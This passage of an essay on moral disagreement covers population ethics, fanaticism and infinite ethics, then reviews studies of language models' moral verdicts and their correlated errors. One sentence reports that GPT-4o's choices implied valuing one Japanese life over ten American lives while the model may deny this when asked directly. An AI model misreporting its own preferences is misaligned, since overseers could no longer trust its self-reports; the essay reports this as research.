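People with strong arms usually have a strong grip too, but the person with the strongest arms probably doesn't have the strongest grip. Alexander took this observation from a commenter on the website LessWrong. Suppose we score options on two criteria, and the scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. With two options, there is an 86% chance that the same one scores higher on both criteria. With a thousand options, the chance that the same one is best on both is a little under 40%, and with a million it is about 20%. A larger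 set has more options just behind the winner on the first criterion, and any of them might beat it on the second.

Alexander applies this to happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful people find their lives. Everyone can still agree that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. We learn the word "happy" from clear cases like these, so two people could use it for years without noticing that they mean slightly different things.

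Alexander thinks we learned morality in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and deontologists all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, so such cases give us little reason to choose between their theories. But a utilitarian with unlimited power might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a believer might have everyone sing hymns for ever. This disagreement is greater than a correlation of 0.9 between the theories would suggest. With that correlation, the best of a million options by one criterion is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and we should expect it to be about 4.4 above average by the other, which is still excellent. The believer would not consider a universe full of rats on heroin excellent. Alexander therefore prefers to compare moral theories to train lines that share a track through San Francisco and then run to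 opposite ends of the region.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about theories of well-being in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They compare such theories to curves that pass through the same few points but can be far apart everywhere else.

### Agreement about means

People with very different values agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that this is weak evidence of shared values, because such things are useful for almost any purpose. For example, two people can both favour health without either thinking it good in itself. A hedonist, who thinks well-being consists only in pleasant experiences, wants people to be healthy because illness is unpleasant. Someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what you want favours health because illness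 makes it harder to get nearly anything else.

On this argument, the agreement between a hedonist and a desire theorist will fade as people get better at pursuing what they ultimately value. Both would put curing common diseases and ending extreme poverty near the top of a list of improvements to the world. Once society has done these things, the hedonist may want to create lives of uninterrupted bliss with hardly any desires in them. The desire theorist may want people to have strong desires and fulfil them, even if this brings little pleasure. Each could think that the other's ideal wastes most of what we might have achieved.

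This doesn't show that people disagree about ends, but the PhilPapers Survey does, since philosophers in it were divided over what makes a life go well. The argument may also explain some of the practical agreement Wedgwood pointed to. Almost any moral theory will condemn ordinary murder, since people have to be alive to enjoy themselves, get what they want or make rational choices.

### Ten billion people or ten trillion

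The clearest conflicts between the theories are in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Suppose a life at level 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life at 100 is excellent. Outcome A has 10 billion lives at 100, and outcome Z has 10 trillion at 1.

| What we compare | A | Z | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
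| Total well-being | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | Z |
| Average well-being | 100 | 1 | A |
| Total above a critical level of 2 | 980 billion | −10 trillion | A |

On the critical-level view, a life improves the world only by the amount that its welfare exceeds some positive level, here 2. Each life in A therefore counts for 98 and each life in Z for −1. This makes Z worse than a world with nobody in it, even though everyone in Z has a life worth living.

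These three views rank outcomes differently only when the number of people varies. For a fixed population, Harsanyi's average and the total give the same ranking, and so does the critical-level figure, since it is the total minus twice the number of people.

What Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears note in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (2021) that Sidgwick had already seen that the total view implies this. They paraphrase Parfit's description of life in the larger population, which he calls Z, as eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

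The average view avoids this conclusion but has a problem that seems worse. Suppose A already exists and we must add either 10 billion people at 1 or 1 billion people in misery at −100. The first addition lowers the average to 50.5 and the second only to about 82, so on the average view we should add the people in misery. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. The critical-level view also implies it when the alternative is to add more than 102 billion people at 1. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a view that works like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones, but it implies the Sadistic Conclusion too.

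Parfit's Triple Theory has the same problem. Under it, we should follow the principles that would make things go best, so we cannot apply it to choices between outcomes like A and Z until we know which is better.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

We might hope that somebody will eventually find a view without such implications. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that nobody can, if the following conditions are all required:

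1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. It is worth making one person slightly worse off if this gives enough other people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living.
3. It is worth making one person slightly worse off if this brings enough people who were below her up to her new level.
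4. There is some number of people with bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many.
5. Whatever population already exists, there is some group of people with excellent lives, and some group with terrible lives, such that adding the first group is at least as good as adding the second together with any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

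The total view breaks the fifth condition. If we added a billion people at −100 to Z, its total would still be 9.9 trillion, far more than A's. Arrhenius calls this sort of result the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He points out that someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, perhaps because she thinks suffering matters more than happiness. The average and critical-level views break the fourth condition.

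*Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* contains a simpler argument. Its premise is that adding enough people can always make up for lowering everyone's well-being by one small step. If we start with 10 billion people at 100, some larger number at 99 is at least as good, then some still larger number at 98, and so on down to 1. If each step took 10% more people, we would end with about 125 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, and this outcome would be at least as good as the original 10 billion at 100. To avoid this conclusion, we have to say either that at some point no number of people with slightly worse lives is enough, or that "at least as good as" is not transitive.

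Most people find all five conditions plausible, so the theorem shows a conflict within their own beliefs rather than a disagreement between philosophers. At least one of the conditions must be false, but logic does not determine which. Two people who reason perfectly might therefore reject different conditions and permanently disagree about how to rank A and Z, just as they might when resolving conflicting beliefs through reflective equilibrium.

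However, the theorem is not evidence that there is no correct ranking. People once found it obvious that a collection must be larger than any part of it, but Cantor's method of pairing the even numbers with the whole numbers conflicted with that belief. Mathematicians gave up the belief for infinite collections. Population ethicists may likewise have to reject a very plausible claim, although they have not agreed on which one.

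Deontologists also need a view about population. According to *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, any reasonable moral theory has to take account of the number of people and their well-being in determining which acts are right. A deontologist who thinks we may not kill the young man in Transplant still has to decide whether to vote for a policy that leads to A or one that leads to Z.

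### What specialists agreed about

In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and others, many of them leading specialists in population ethics, published an unusual joint statement in *Utilitas* titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021). They agreed that a theory is not inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They also agreed that the fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other features of a theory are important and may turn out to be decisive.

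The signatories explicitly declined to endorse or reject the Repugnant Conclusion, which holds that Z is better than A. They gave several reasons for their three claims, and some signatories reject some of those reasons. Their agreement is therefore about how to choose between theories. This is still useful, because researchers who agree on what counts as an objection are more likely to make progress. But 29 people who chose to sign a statement are not a representative sample of the field, and *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* reports that most philosophers seem to find the conclusion unacceptable.

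Late in life, Parfit called some of his earlier reasoning against it a mistake, because we cannot reject strong arguments just by saying that their conclusions are implausible.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

The theories also conflict when an outcome is extremely good but extremely unlikely. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" with 100 billion people alive at any time, all of them happy and free. They compare a guarantee of this utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future and otherwise leads to extinction.

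They estimate that we could ever affect about 10²² stars. Suppose the utopia occupies one star system, every other star could support one just as good, and value simply adds up. The best future is then worth 10²² such utopias, and the gamble about 10¹⁷. Most people would think it crazy to prefer the gamble. Even ranking it higher seems absurd, though someone could do so and still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

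Philosophers call a view fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of a good enough outcome above a guarantee of a more modest one. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose you have a ticket that is sure to win a prize. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket with 99% as much chance of winning a prize a million times as good. This seems like an excellent exchange, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 1,000 exchanges, your chance of winning anything is about 0.004%. But if each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first.

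The argument has the same structure as the descent from A to Z and leaves similar options. We can accept the last ticket, deny transitivity, or say that at some point no prize, however large, is worth a tiny loss of probability.

Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism largely because he thinks the alternatives are worse. If we put an upper limit on how good the universe can be, for example, an extra happy life adds less to a universe that already contains many. Whether we should take a gamble could then depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies, even though nothing we do will affect them. This seems a serious problem, but it is not obviously worse than giving up a guaranteed utopia for a one in 100,000 chance of something better.

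### How bounded and unbounded views rank large futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the distinction between views with and without an upper limit to ask how hard it would be to achieve a "mostly great" future, one more than half as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. They measure how good a future is with gambles, much as Harsanyi's followers measure utility. A future is less than half as good as the best one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

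The unbounded views they take most seriously are linear, which means that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

On bounded views, value approaches a limit, so a fairly small civilization can already be close to it. But the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose one common-sense utopia produces one unit of good, and *x* units of good count for *x*/(*x* + 1). One unit then counts for 0.5, and no amount counts for more than 1. We can apply the formula to the good and the bad separately and subtract the results, or we can subtract the bad from the good first and apply the formula to the difference.

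| Future | Linear, as a share of the best | Bounded, good and bad separately | Bounded, good and bad together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia around one star | 1/10²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 10²² stars, one star's worth bad | Almost 1 | About 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| All 10²² stars, 1% bad | 0.98 | About 0 | Almost 1 |

On the linear view, the small utopia is almost worthless compared with the best future. On the bounded view that counts good and bad separately, the small utopia is as good as a civilization across 10²² stars with one star's worth of bad things. If 1% of that civilization is bad, the civilization is no better than extinction on this view.

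The remaining view seems easier to satisfy, but it has an odd implication. Suppose a million galaxies of good things exactly balance a million galaxies of bad ones. The overall value is 0, the same as extinction. Making the tiny change of adding one utopia around one star raises the value to 0.5, halfway to the limit.

These bounded views count only the difference our civilization makes. If the limit applies to the whole universe instead, our contribution is probably such a small part of the total that the view is almost linear over the range we can affect.

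Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are "fussy", meaning that they count only a narrow range of futures as mostly great. They suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is only about 0.02. Two people who agree about five factors could therefore disagree about nearly all of a future's value because they disagree about the sixth. For example, a universe full of blissful machines might be close to ideal for a hedonist and nearly worthless to someone who values knowledge and friendship.

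Their argument covers only views that can compare any two futures and that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks that two wonderful futures may be incomparable. Fussiness concerns how futures compare with the very best one, so a linear utilitarian can think that a common-sense utopia achieves almost none of our potential and still agree with everyone else that it would be much better than the world today.

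Someone who doesn't know which view is right cannot easily compromise by averaging them. Suppose she gives equal weight to one unbounded view and two bounded ones. The unbounded view values a common-sense utopia at 0.0001 of the best future, and the bounded views each value it at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so a gamble with a 54% chance of the best future and a 46% chance of extinction seems slightly better than the utopia. But this calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill try other ways of putting the views on one scale, and some of them change which option ranks higher.

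### Infinitely many people

Some leading cosmological theories allow the universe to be infinite. If it contains infinitely many people, two principles that seem almost undeniable conflict:

- If an outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better.
- It makes no difference who is at which level of well-being.

In one world, infinitely many people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Those with odd numbers are at level 1 and those with even numbers are at 0. A second world is the same except that person 2 is also at 1. The second world is better by the first principle, because person 2 gains and nobody loses. But each world has infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so we can use Cantor's kind of pairing to turn one world into the other just by rearranging who is at which level. The two worlds are therefore equally good by the second principle.

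Both principles were used in the derivations of utilitarianism, where together with expected utility theory they led to adding up utilities. They are compatible for a finite population, but for an infinite one we must restrict at least one of them. The usual suggestion is to apply the second principle only when a finite number of people change places. This removes the contradiction, but the restricted principle no longer implies that the first world would be just as good if the odd-numbered and even-numbered people swapped levels, even though this seems obvious.

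Adding up well-being does not help, because the total is infinite in both worlds. Taken literally, the total view implies that saving a life in an infinite universe makes the world no better. A Kantian has less trouble, because she can think she ought to help person 2 without first ranking whole worlds. But if she also wants to say that the world is better when she succeeds, she has the same problem.

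### Whether we can trust intuitions about extreme cases

Some philosophers respond that we should not trust our reactions to cases like Z, and Zuber and colleagues list several reasons why. Nobody can really picture ten trillion people, and we are bad at seeing how many small benefits add up to a large one. We may imagine ourselves living in A or Z, and prefer A because we would rather have a good life. We may also picture a life "barely worth living" as worse than it is, and so think of Z as full of people who would be better off not existing.

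These are good reasons to put less weight on the feeling that Z is repugnant, but they do less to undermine the other conditions in Arrhenius's theorem. Judging that it is wrong to add people in misery when one could add people with lives worth living does not require imagining trillions of people.

The reply also makes the disagreement harder to resolve. Moral philosophers have no experiment to test whether Z is better than A, so they use their intuitions about such cases as evidence, somewhat as physicists use observations. If we ignore those intuitions, we have less evidence for choosing between the total, average and critical-level views. We could still prefer the simplest theory, but philosophers may disagree about how much simplicity matters.

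### Whether anyone has to make extreme choices

Another reply is that nobody will ever have to choose between A and Z. Arrhenius's proof relies on conditions that refer to "any number" of people, but real populations have limits. Arrhenius and colleagues argue that if we consider only populations below some size, a ranking can satisfy suitably limited versions of all the conditions. For example, in moving step by step from A to Z, we might run out of possible people before we reached lives barely worth living.

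The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change warned that our conclusions about climate policy depend greatly on whether society should promote total well-being, average well-being or something else. Arrhenius and colleagues answer that, given the facts about the climate, every plausible view might recommend the same policy. If so, governments can act without waiting for philosophers to agree.

We can rely on convergence when one policy is better on every view, but we have to check each case. The views can disagree even without populations in the trillions. Suppose one policy leads to 10 billion people with an average welfare of 50, and another to 12 billion with an average of 45. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher total, 540 billion against 500 billion. The second is also better on a critical-level view with a critical level of 2, by 516 billion to 480 billion.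 Governments influence family size whenever they set taxes or pay for childcare, so they already face this kind of choice.

Future choices may also be more unusual than present ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people could one day settle other star systems and design digital minds, perhaps beginning within decades if AI speeds up industrial growth. These predictions are speculative, but people with such powers would have to choose between creating a moderate number of excellent lives and creating a vast number of much poorer ones. Supporters of the total view and supporters of the critical-level view may disagree about which to choose.

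## Moral verdicts across different language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of human writing. Its developer then uses post-training to shape its behaviour and the values expressed in its answers. Researchers can put the same moral question to models from many developers, thousands of times. The models give the same answer in most clear cases and different answers in some contested ones, much as philosophers do. But because the models were trained on much of the same writing, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

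### Clear cases and contested ones

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models from five developers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. The scenarios ranged from Transplant and other trolley-style cases to editing the genes of embryos. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted as its verdict. Agreement was 0.78 as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

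All five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. For instance, they all permitted turning the trolley, as most philosophers do. They disagreed on the other 21, which included versions of the footbridge case, torturing a prisoner to find a ticking bomb, breaking taboos in ways that harm nobody, and autonomous weapons. Philosophers disagree about many of these too. Madur warns that the models had almost certainly seen the famous cases in training, so on the easy ones they may have been repeating a standard answer.

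Alpha on the 21 disputed scenarios was only 0.08, but the models disagreed less than this suggests. Madur chose these scenarios because at least one model dissented, so agreement on them had to be low. When five models split four to one, 6 of the 10 pairs of models agree, and when they split three to two, 4 do. The average was 5.4 agreeing pairs per scenario, so about 15 of the 21 scenarios had a single dissenter.

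Models disagree more often when researchers look for difficult scenarios. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for gaps in developers' specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and had models write requests that brought pairs of these values into conflict. One request was for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied, and the researchers used a model to score how strongly each reply favoured each value, from 0 to 6.

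Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced wide disagreement across most models. These figures aren't comparable with Madur's, because a seven-point scale leaves more room to differ than a yes-or-no answer, and many of the requests were about how to help someone rather than which acts are wrong.

Models can also agree on a ranking when their preferences are weak. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) reports 29,134 choices that ten models from nine developers made between pairs of acts or combinations of acts. The researchers grouped the acts under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, five concerns that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt considers basic to morality, and rated the acts with the Elo system used in chess. Sanctity got the lowest average rating in all ten models, and authority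 got the highest in eight. But authority averaged only 47 points more than sanctity, a lead that would give a chess player an expected score of about 57%. The order of the other three concerns varied from model to model.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares language models with human annotators. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on moral labels 91.2% of the time on average, slightly more often than the annotators did (88.1%). Each model matched the human majority in 88% to 89% of cases. However, the models and the annotators agreed less on the moral grounds they gave for the labels than on the labels themselves.

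### Whether the verdicts fit one theory

Madur also had each model label its verdict with the theory behind it, choosing from utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualism and "other". No model chose the same theory every time. Gemini came closest, choosing utilitarianism about 59% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose deontology in 41% of its answers and utilitarianism in 30%, and DeepSeek's answers were split almost evenly between the two. All five models labelled their verdict on turning the trolley utilitarian. They chose virtue ethics, the most popular theory in the PhilPapers Survey, in only a minority of answers.

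When Madur switched on "thinking mode", in which a model generates some reasoning before it answers, the models changed their verdicts on 1% to 9% of scenarios and their theories on 9% to 19%. The theories changed more often partly because a model has six theory labels to choose from and only two verdicts. But the difference also fits the suspicion that many philosophers reach a verdict first and look for a theory afterwards.

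A label may not describe what produced the verdict. Madur searched the reasoning that developers disclose for words typical of each theory, such as "categorical imperative". When such words appeared, they matched the label 92% of the time for DeepSeek and Qwen but only 24% for Claude. The figure for Claude is very uncertain because only 25 of its 286 passages contained any such words.

### Whether more reasoning or capability brings agreement

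If reasoning led to moral truth, we might expect models to agree more when they reason more. Over the whole set of scenarios, thinking mode barely changed agreement, with alpha moving from 0.78 to 0.79. On the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7, but Madur had selected those scenarios because the models disagreed about them the first time. Some of that disagreement was probably noise, so asking again would have produced more agreement even if thinking had no effect. In thinking mode, a model dissented on four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous.

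In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot". From these choices they estimated the utility each model assigned to every outcome. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues call this "utility convergence" and suggest that overlapping training data is the likely cause.

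Part of the trend may come from better measurement. Mazeika and colleagues also found that weaker models contradicted themselves more often, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose two weak models have identical underlying preferences, but half the variation in each one's measured utilities is noise. The two sets of measured utilities will have a correlation of only about 0.5. If the noise falls to 5% in their successors, the correlation will rise to 0.95, although the underlying preferences are no more alike.

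*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. It finds that larger models vary less in how closely they match human preferences, which may mean that they are approaching a shared set of values or just that they answer more consistently. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend using a questionnaire based on Haidt's theory. Models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew with capability. Both trends could be real, since two people can rank outcomes alike while disagreeing about whether loyalty or purity matters morally.

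Even if capable models are converging, they may not be converging on anything true. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Hardly anyone would defend that, and according to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. These preferences also may not be very stable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models' rankings of countries changed with the deployment context.

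### What changes a model's verdict

Language models' verdicts on a case, like people's, sometimes change for no obvious reason. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier study of the trolley and footbridge cases. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the trolley question 30% of the time, compared with 41.5% in the original study. Nine days later, with the same prompt and model, the figure was 14%. The drop may have come from a change in how OpenAI runs the model, which outside researchers cannot see.

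Rewording a scenario had less effect in Madur's study. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine of the ten scenarios, though ten is too few for a precise estimate.

Some apparent changes of verdict are only changes in the use of "yes". If someone asks "Isn't this wrong?", a "yes" can mean that it is wrong or, in some languages, that it isn't. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages on up to 105 moral stories. When they scored only the opening "yes" or "no" after negative questions, the pattern of verdicts had a median correlation of 0.67 with the pattern from reading the whole sentence. Reading whole sentences gave nearly the same pattern however they worded the question (0.94). *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also separates a model's stance from its habits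 of answering. In 1.35 million replies to 18 dilemmas, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ranked the dilemmas in broadly the same order.

Huang, Lu and Cai then removed what the models had in common in each language and compared what was left. With one way of asking, a model's remaining pattern was closest to its own pattern in another language in 39 of 48 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. When models answered in free sentences, this happened in only 15 cases. Models therefore seem to have some moral leanings of their own that persist across languages, but how clearly these show depends on the form of the answer.

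The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which models' answers to Moral Machine dilemmas matched human preferences well in some languages and poorly in others. Models also exaggerated those preferences, almost always choosing options that people favoured only somewhat. It is unclear why language matters. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tested whether models' moral ratings reflect the institutions that speakers of nine languages live under. Ratings varied no more between languages for the 15 stories where institutions mattered than for the 9 where they did not.

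Models pick up some of their moral views before post-training. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, studied models that had only learned to predict text. They used an algorithm to find moral labels that fit together, without using human judgments, and concluded that these models already had some capacity for moral reasoning. This would help explain why models from rival companies agree so often.

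Post-training can change those views. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. Zhang and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to favour the same values. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models favoured efficiency. But a written specification leaves much undecided. The five OpenAI models often disagreed despite sharing a specification, and when Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether replies complied with that specification, each pair agreed only about 70% of the time.

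Models' moral verdicts can also change when they discuss a dilemma with other models. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares six models answering alone with the same models talking in pairs and threes. In dilemmas that involve directly harming one person to help others, as in the footbridge case, all six judged the harm more acceptable in a group. Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently because people become more sensitive to outcomes, whereas the models became either less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial. Utilitarians and Kantians might disagree about whether the shift improved the models' judgments.

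### Counting independent opinions

Agreement among ten language models is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outnumbered.

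Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. Averaging their opinions reduces the variance of the error to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n* times that of a single judge. Independent judges would reduce it to 1/*n*. The group is therefore worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. If ten models have a correlation of 0.6, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more models hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 1.7.

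Researchers have measured the correlation on tasks with known answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models that judge which reply to a request is better, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) covers models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces the correction to Kish's 1965 work and applies it to models that classify software.

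| Study | Models | Average correlation | Worth in independent opinions | Limit with any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

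The software figure is a correlation between the models' answers, and the other three are correlations between their errors. The difference matters because good judges will give similar answers just by being right.

Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Two models in the study, from different companies with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Shared sources probably explain part of the correlation. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.49 among 13 model judges on two datasets labelled by people, and 0.71 on one labelled by GPT-4.

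Nobody can measure *r* for moral verdicts in the same way, because there is no agreed answer key to identify the errors. Madur's alpha of 0.78 can't replace it, since alpha would be just as high if the models agreed because they were right. We can only use a figure from other tasks. There is some reason to think *r* is higher in ethics, because developers train models to give answers that people will accept, and no experiment can correct a mistake the models all share.

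The discount makes a large difference. Suppose, as with the ten ethicists considered earlier, that each model has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that all ten agree. If the models were independent, each would multiply the odds by 1.5, and together they would raise the probability from 50% to 98%. If they count as only 1.6 independent opinions, the probability rises to only about 65%. This calculation is rough, because the formula applies to averages, not votes, but it gives an idea of how much shared training could matter.

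### Philosophers who trained alike

The same formula applies to people. Most philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey belonged to one tradition, and they will have read many of the same books and discussed the same cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If ethicists' errors were similarly correlated, 300 ethicists would be equivalent to about ten independent opinions at a correlation of 0.1 and about three at 0.3. They would be equivalent to only one if they had all absorbed their views from the same politics.

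The real correlation among ethicists is as hard to measure as the correlation among models, for the same reason. It is probably lower, because universities reward philosophers for finding fault with the accepted view, and because philosophers grew up in different families and often in different countries. But philosophers may be much less independent on a question like slavery, where everyone around them already agrees, than on the footbridge case.

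The formula also assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, but people and models come in groups. Twenty judges from one tradition, with a correlation of 0.6, are worth about 1.6 independent opinions. If ten of them instead come from a second tradition with the same internal correlation but no correlation with the first, each group is worth about 1.6 and the two together about 3.1. We would therefore learn more from asking ten Confucians than from asking another thousand analytic philosophers. By the same reasoning, a model trained on different writing would add more than another model trained on the usual data.

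### Models with different moral reading

Researchers have begun to build such models, mainly to study history. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with Talkie, a model trained only on English text published before 1930. The two models gave opposite answers to ten of twelve moral questions. One of Talkie's answers described spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", but its answers went both ways when the researchers repeated the question.

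The study's design produced part of this contrast. The researchers wanted contested questions, and they took four of the twelve from a list of survey items on which public opinion had moved furthest. GPT-5.5 often took neither side, so they made it choose. Talkie also reflects the views of its own period imperfectly, since it matched the oldest available Gallup polls on only five of eight questions. Still, ten disagreements out of twelve are hard to explain if models find moral truths regardless of the text they are trained on.

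Other models depend on their sources in the same way. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models on Polish text from before 1918. When prompted with a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, one of them produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness.

These results describe models' verdicts before the models have been given opposing arguments. A more informative experiment would train several models on separate moral traditions, give them the same facts and the best arguments from the other traditions, and test whether their verdicts converged. The developers would have to avoid teaching all the models the same values in post-training, since that alone would produce agreement. They would also have to present arguments from every side. If a model trained on text up to 1930 were given only modern arguments and then produced modern verdicts, it might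 just be imitating the last thing it read.

Agreement after all this would count for much more than the current agreement between Claude and GPT. It would be especially striking if a model rejected something that nearly all its sources approved of, for example if one trained only on text from before 1750 concluded that slavery is wrong. An anti-realist could still point out that people wrote all the training text, and that people everywhere dislike pain and need one another's help. Mackie would expect people with similar ways of life to write down similar morals. But the experiment would at least rule out the simpler explanation that the models agree because they were trained on the same books.

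Nobody can run this comparison properly yet. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists models whose training text ends in 1875, 1899, 1900, 1913 and 1930, but the largest, Talkie, is small by current standards, and Yakura and colleagues found it less able than modern models to stay coherent in a long conversation. The models' training texts presumably also overlap a great deal, since most of what was available up to 1875 could also be used to train a model that stops in 1930. A model trained on texts from another tradition would be more useful. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one trained from scratch on Classical Chinese, but for research on historical language rather than ethics. It would be useful to have a verdict on Transplant from a much more capable model trained on Mozi and Mencius but not on Kant or Bentham.

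## Where idealized moral reasoning would end up

Philosophers and language models both reason imperfectly, so their moral disagreements might disappear among reasoners who had all the facts, made no mistakes and had unlimited time. Because nobody can observe such reasoners, predictions about them rest on arguments about what reasoning can do and what it must start from.

### Smith's fully rational agents

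Michael Smith expected agreement, and the historical record was only one of his reasons. Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) separates two claims in Smith's *The Moral Problem*. The first is that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires about what to do. The second is that we can be fairly confident they would.

For Smith, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. She imagines her options vividly, isn't depressed or apathetic, and wants her desires to be coherent and justified. These conditions don't specify what she must want, so it would be a discovery if every such agent wanted the same things.

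Smith needed convergence to avoid relativism. Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that two people's desires can differ even though both sets are coherent and neither person seems to be mistaken. If what is desirable varied with the person in this way, morality would not be objective. Requiring everyone's ideal desires to agree solves this problem without adding mysterious moral properties to the world.

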